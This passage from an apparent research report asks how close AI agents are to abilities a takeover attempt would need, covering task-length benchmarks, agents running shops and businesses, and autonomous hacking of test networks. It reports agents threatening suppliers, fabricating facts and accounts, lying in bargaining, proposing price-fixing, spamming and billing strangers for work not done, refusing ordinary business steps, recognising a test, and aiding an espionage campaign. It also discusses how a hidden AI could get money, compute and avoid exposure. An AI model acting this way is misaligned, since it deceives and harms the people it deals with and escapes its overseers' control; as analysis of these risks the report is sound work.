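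Fithian's result also implies that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, where all the recent models are, difficulty rises almost steadily with task length, so this difference doesn't explain away the growth of 2026.

The flatter curve means that a system attempting a takeover would fail at more short tasks than the half-life model predicts. But if its failures cluster in particular kinds of task and it knows which kinds, it could plan around them in a way it could not with random failures.

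METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If so, the 14 minutes in the half-life column would become about 2 hours 20 minutes after a year. The early 2026 figures are some reason to doubt this. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon rose by only 27%, while the 50% horizon rose by more than 80%. But two models are too few to establish a change of trend, especially with errors this large.

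### Whether long projects need a long horizon

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that measuring tasks by their length may stop making sense beyond a few weeks of work. (Cotra has joined METR since debating Narayanan.) A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of one failed test, is almost impossible to divide among workers, because each action depends on everything before it. For a month-long project, people usually write a plan, split it into pieces and hand these to different workers. Few tasks inherently take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour.

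If this were true without limit, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would plan and others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records so thorough that none had to understand the whole project. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could do without understanding the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and they could do far more of this record-keeping than a human team would tolerate.

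Splitting a long task into pieces helps when each piece is checked, and redone if it is bad, before the next one starts. Without those checks, under the half-life model, ten four-hour pieces have the same chance of all succeeding as one 40-hour task. If each try has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, a checkable piece gets done within five tries 97% of the time. This works well for writing software, which can be tested, but much less well for deciding whom to trust with a secret, because the first try counts and the result may take months to appear.

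### How far to trust the figures

The measured horizon depends partly on how many tokens, or small chunks of text, METR lets a model use on a task. If the limit is too low, a model that was still making progress counts as having failed, and this affects long tasks most. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that larger token limits raise the measured horizon. METR does check whether a model had enough tokens, but there may be no single right amount. A system with a stolen data centre could use far more tokens on a task than a tester would allow, and one hiding on a few rented machines might have to use fewer.

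By February 2026 the old set also had few tasks left that were hard for the newest models. It had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for its estimated 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon could be barely longer than Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long.

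Replacing the tasks is slow and expensive. When METR (2026) introduced the set it used from January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. According to the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, even the incomplete set of human times behind the earlier tasks took several researcher-years, and the cost of building and timing tasks should grow exponentially with their length. The discussion also notes that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so a test built from self-contained tasks becomes less realistic as the tasks get longer.

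Nathan Witkin thinks the graph is too flawed to fix. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the 2025 paper used about three successful human times per task, from people METR found mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most still earned more by going slowly. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems in METR's own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A five-hour task in the graph might therefore take someone who knows the code an hour.

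This mostly affects the level of the graph. The errors would change the doubling time only if they differed between short and long tasks. Witkin thinks they do, since a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Witkin's complaint would lower them.

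ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time. But the bias would have to get much worse within the range of task lengths that models crossed in 2025 and 2026 to bring the doubling time from 3.6 months back to seven. It seems safer to trust the growth rate than any particular horizon.

Companies may also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks, by its count, determine the results in the range of a few hours. Most are hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, and they are publicly described, so a company could buy or generate similar ones for training. This is a fair criticism of the graph, but it gives little reason to worry less about takeover, because a model trained on hacking exercises does become better at hacking.

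### How different the tasks are from real work

The stronger objection is that the test tasks differ from real work. METR listed the differences in its 2025 paper, and Witkin quotes them. A computer scores every task, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. The agent does not compete or cooperate with other agents, rarely has to save a scarce resource, and works in an environment that changes little unless it acts. A takeover attempt would differ on every point, since opponents would react and some mistakes would end the attempt. METR also scored its tasks for messiness, and in 2025 no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

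Later work by METR provides similar evidence. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests on a well-known benchmark. However, METR also found exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

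In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares the graph, at the 80% success rate, with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. METR had not tested all of the same models, so he estimated their METR horizons from a general index of AI capability. The estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he gets a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's would be about 12 minutes.

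The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about four hours and the gap about twentyfold. Naam also discusses the reply that some real requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil. If more than one in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have usually completed them.

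There is also a gap at a 50% success rate, where impossible requests matter less. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI's figure for these two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and doubled over seven months. Under the half-life model, this means the horizon doubles about every seven and a half months. With the flatter curve of Opus 4.6, the same two percentages mean it doubles in less than three months. Performance on real work may therefore be falling further behind the benchmark or following at a fixed distance. At the present pace, a fixed gap of fifteen-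 or twentyfold would mean a delay of 14 to 16 months.

### Two forecasts against the later data

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours for the end of 2026.

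The task length GPT-6 Astra can manage, a working week, is at the upper end of the January range and well below the March guess. So the first forecast was somewhat too low, and the correction seems to have gone too far. However, Cotra's March guess was about tasks like the old ones, and the new tasks are more open-ended. Cotra also noted in March that agents could already do some extremely well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

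A more cautious forum forecast from April 2026 put AI at even odds of completing month-long plans only in 2029. A working month is about 167 hours. If task length starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a month in the spring of 2027, about two years earlier than forecast. If it starts at the two or three hours in OpenAI's own research, they would reach a month in the summer of 2028 at the same rate, or in early 2030 at the old seven-month rate. The forecast already looks too slow for software tasks with clear goals, but it is still reasonable for plans in messier settings, such as a takeover attempt.

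### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

All of these dates would move if AI made AI research faster. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

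Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

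The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much AI contributed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models roughly doubled too, in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training later. This explanation is hard to dismiss because METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

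A second sign of acceleration is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its figures for 13 models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

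gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Growth sped up around March 2026, when OpenAI had a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the faster growth is partly OpenAI catching up on delayed progress, and it should end once OpenAI has caught up.

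Better prediction also does not necessarily let models finish longer tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Broader indexes of capability show no such break in trend. METR's hypothesis for why, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a large improvement in the underlying model may not produce an equally large one in test scores.

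The Anthropic figures come mostly from well-specified tasks, the kind at which models were already strong. A speed-up confined to those tasks would lengthen horizons in software without improving the weak abilities, so models' abilities would become more uneven for a time. The weak abilities could still improve sooner if faster research finds a way to train them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether better models produce enough further improvement when the supply of computing power stays fixed.

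## Agents left to run a shop or an open-ended project

The tasks behind METR's time horizons rarely involve people who haggle, complain or lie, but running a shop means dealing with them every day. Keeping a vending machine stocked is much easier than most programming, but the work goes on for weeks, no test shows whether a price was wise, and suppliers and customers all want a better deal than the shop can afford. Since early 2025, companies have put AI agents in charge of both simulated and real shops. The best agents can now keep a simulated shop running for a year, but most of the real businesses still lose money.

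An agent left alone for this long can forget its plans or drift away from the job. It can make a mistake and fail to notice or fix it. People can also talk it into bad deals. These failures have different remedies, and a system trying to take power would be more exposed to some than to others.

### How a late delivery ruined a simulated business

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, built a simulated vending business called *Vending-Bench* to study how agents handle long-running work. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that had a $2 daily fee. It searched for wholesalers and emailed them to order stock. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, filled the machine and collected the cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The main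 agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes about anything older.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. A person who tried the simulation once, for five hours and without preparation, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapses usually began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived. They came later in the day, so the helper reported that it had nothing to load. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced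 that a supplier had cheated it, sent daily threats, one of which gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

Poor error recovery seems to explain these runs better than forgetting does. If forgetting were the cause, the trouble should have started around the time the agent's memory filled up. But Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point on average, and Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Agents built on GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave them a larger memory. Nine models are too few to rule out a link, but forgetting isn't needed to explain the delivery mistake, because the agent could have checked the storeroom again at any time and didn't.

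### Project Vend's first shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025, with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. Staff called the agent Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

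Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused to help customers obtain anything dangerous, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and its largest loss came from buying a batch of metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

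Customers could talk Claudius into almost any discount. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Persuasion explains the first discounts, but their return suggests that Claudius had also lost track of its decision to stop.

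The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to work after noticing that the date was April 1 and inventing a meeting in which security explained that it was all an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended.

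### Better records, a checklist and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also take payment before ordering. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London, and it largely stopped having weeks with a loss.

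The model and the tools changed together, so it is unclear from the profits how much each contributed. Anthropic counts among the most effective changes a piece of scaffolding that made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both became realistic. The procedure prevented mistakes that Claudius had been bad at noticing afterwards.

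The second agent was much less useful. Anthropic appointed a chief executive, Seymour Cash, also a Claude model, to set targets and limit discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it reported $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 but miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic later stopped with firmer prompts.

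Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which is the weakness of using copies of a model to check one another. A third agent, which designed and sold printed clothing, did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had its own job instead of supervising another agent.

Even with new models and new tools, the agents were still too easy to persuade. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on what to name the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to put Cash back in charge.

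Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried harder to manipulate Claudius. One gave it forged company papers and board minutes that purported to suspend the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. The experiment ended with the machine bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

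### Public projects in the AI Village

The AI Village, which AI Digest started in April 2025, gave agents even less structure. Several models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue a goal for days or weeks while the public watches. The first group raised about $2,000 for charity in its first month or so. The next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. A human volunteer helped run the event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

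The same agents spent hours on a contact list that did not exist, because one had invented it and the others believed it. A later group recruited several dozen human volunteers for an experiment but left out the difference in treatment that the experiment was supposed to test. Using several agents spread the first mistake and did not correct the second. People took part in both projects, which shows that the agents could organize a public activity, but the agents did not reliably check whether it still served its purpose.

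### A simulated year in late 2026

Andon Labs has since made its simulation harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* an agent runs the business for a whole simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end, again starting from $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds the September results and some of the costs:

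| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to keep working at a steady rate through the year. In the original test, every model on average stopped selling before the end of its run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, about four-fifths of the way through, and most of the others had stopped by little more than halfway. The newer test supplies better notes and reminders, so scaffolding explains some of the improvement. But Grok 4.7 earned about $10,000 more than Grok 4.3 on the same test, so better models must account for much of it.

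The remaining weakness is mostly a lack of business skill. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That figure is calculated, and no person has earned it.

A model may also score low partly because it knows it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an item from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model recognized the test and remembered the paper describing how the simulation calculates sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The score doesn't show how well it would have done if it had believed the shop was real.

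*AutoVend* (2026) proposes a similar test with vending machines at several sites, and lists others that researchers have built around supermarkets and online stores. All of these tests have the drawback that a program decides who buys what.

### Real businesses in 2026

Real customers have been harder to win. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models invent their own businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the first round, which began on November 30. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000, a bank account, a website and advertising for every one. The rules forbade unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money:

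| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

These losses do not include the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it hardly traded. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers whose orders it could have filled. Some of this was reluctance and some was bad judgment, so it does not show that the model was unable to sell.

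Fable 5.2 ran five businesses for three days, selling energy reports for building permits, funeral programmes and other small products. They took in $697.91 and lost about $1,013, so it must have spent about $1,710. Only 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses would nearly have broken even. This looks like weak selling rather than a breakdown like those of 2025, though eleven sales in three days are little evidence.

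A rougher test in September went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made nothing. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that a recipient complained in public. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

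Agents also still lose track of what they are doing in longer projects. Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco with a Claude-based manager called Luna. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Written records help only if the agent checks them. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed and carried out the decision, and that agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them. By September the shop was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot.

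### Whether a bad shopkeeper would be a bad conspirator

Being talked into bad deals is the failure that carries over least directly to a takeover attempt. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was generous because it had been trained to be helpful, and so tried to be nice when making business decisions. A system working against people would have less reason to please them.

Models can already bargain ruthlessly when profit is their only instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. Andon Labs also found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games in which it competed with other agents, though Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes that model's plan to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could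 dictate the competitor's prices.

An agent that lies well may still be easy to deceive. The simulated suppliers in these tests were much less inventive than the newsroom staff. An AI system in hiding would have to judge which messages, offers and documents were genuine, and defenders would have good reason to forge them. Failures like the onion contract and the forged board minutes would therefore be a bigger problem for such a system than the discounts, because they came from poor checking as well as a tendency to please people.

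The agents also benefited from working openly. Claudius could ask staff for help, and people stepped in to cancel the illegal contract, restore the real chief executive and remind Luna of its own rules. A hidden system would lose this help. It could write its own checklists, one of the remedies that worked best in Project Vend, but it would have to know which mistakes to guard against. It might deal with fewer people and so have fewer chances to be fooled, but any spam or false invoices it sent could still expose it.

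Backlund and Petersson point out that many scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire money. Here the real businesses support the sceptics more strongly than the simulation does. GPT-6 Sol ended a simulated year with more than $14,000, and its computing cost $104. The Stockholm café managed by an agent called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the cost of running the model often equals or exceeds the day's revenue. An agent that had to pay for its computing from earnings like the café's could not keep running for long, let alone pay for more copies.

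But weak business skill would limit a takeover attempt only if the system had to earn money. A system that could break into other people's computers could get computing power without selling anything. Fable 5.2's results also suggest that the best models may be close to breaking even, at least before computing costs.

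## Multi-step hacking, from human-steered in 2025 to unaided in 2026

In 2025, AI agents could already do most of the technical work of breaking into a company's computers, but people chose the targets, made the risky decisions and checked the results. By November 2026, two OpenAI models could take over a well-secured test network without help. Much of the change came from better models, but the later tests also had no active defenders, so some of the decisions people made in 2025 no longer arose.

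### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

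The group had written a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. The program kept track of each attack and carried results from one session to the next, so a campaign could run for days. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

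People made the high-stakes decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorized the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and made the final decision on which data to take. This took them little time. In one case, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

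Claude's main weakness was in checking its own work. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators had to verify everything, which slowed the campaign but did not stop it. Anthropic considers this problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password is easy to catch by trying it, but a "secret" that is already public is harder to catch because someone has to doubt it before they will check. Anthropic does not report how much time the checking took, or how many intrusions failed because of false findings.

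Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Outsiders could check little of the account because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would help other companies look for the same intruders. The estimate of 80% to 90% relies on the volume and timing of requests, which reached several per second. That is faster than a person can type, but an ordinary script can do it, and the group's own program managed the order of the stages. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much labour Claude saved than of how much of the attack it could have run alone.

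Agents soon needed less human help. RAND, a US research institute, had given people a set of hacking puzzles, eight hours and a chatbot running one of the best models of August 2025. Even the technically trained participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, running newer models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

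The models had improved, and people had also begun using them as agents rather than chatbots. An agent runs a command, reads the error and tries again, so a person no longer has to carry out each suggestion and describe what went wrong.

### How a test network measures an attack

Puzzles like these test one skill at a time, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test agents on whole attacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open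 Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The agent starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. AISI counts how many steps in the sequence the agent completes within 100 million tokens and averages the count over several runs, usually ten, so a model can show progress without ever finishing. The network has no defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version in May:

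| Model | Results published | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The early version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of its network. According to Epoch AI, people disagreed that spring about whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5 because there were two versions. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the later one was much better.

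### What the unfinished runs had in common

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes three runs in ten would get each step right about 96% of the time, and its failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. The early Mythos Preview's failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, since its overall average was 22. So it got through the earlier steps fairly dependably and then failed more often at harder ones later on.

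An agent may stall there because it lacks the hacking skill for that step, or because it has lost track of a long operation and can no longer plan. AISI points out that you can't tell which from the record of completed steps. For example, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

Results on shorter tasks suggest that much of the difficulty came from chaining many steps together. AISI also has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. Yet neither model could reliably finish a 20-hour attack made of many parts. The comparison is not conclusive, since the attack may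 include individual steps harder than anything in the six tasks.

Other researchers found problems with both skill and planning. The security company Irregular designed its *CyScenarioBench* to record when agents drift off task, plan their way into dead ends, or troubleshoot badly. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which presents another set of test networks, found that the best systems overlooked possible ways in and struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. Their results also varied widely between runs.

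Larger token budgets and repeating the whole attack both helped, and both were fairly cheap. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the token limit, and AISI expects that they would have gone further with more tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs.

The other was a better harness. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the US contractor Booz Allen tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap harness closed the gap. The models that gained from it must already have had most of the hacking skill they needed, since ordinary software could supply what they lacked.

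Progress on single tasks was also speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the models it tested could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees these gains partly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, so hacking ability can grow even when developers are not training for it.

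### The network with no planted way in

The Last Ones had deliberate weaknesses for an agent to find, but AISI spent five months building its next large test, a network called Zero Energy, without any. It announced the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its machines. The agents began on a computer attached to the network, with no user account on it, and AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

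Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give these figures from AISI:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

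The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

According to AISI, the two models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different machines. They also built their own tools and repaired them when they broke. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. METR's 2023 agents lacked this kind of error recovery, which the two models sustained for many hours.

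The conditions were easier than an attacker would face in a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which mainly affects their willingness to attack rather than their ability. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

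A misconfigured router in AISI's range also let the models reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge, so the test provides much less evidence about that first stage. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded.

Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, no staff and no forgotten old machines. It could be easier to attack than a real company, or harder, because old machines and careless staff give intruders extra ways in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a path that nobody planted. The result on that narrower question is clear, but twelve successes in twelve runs do not establish perfect reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in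 all twelve about one time in twenty.

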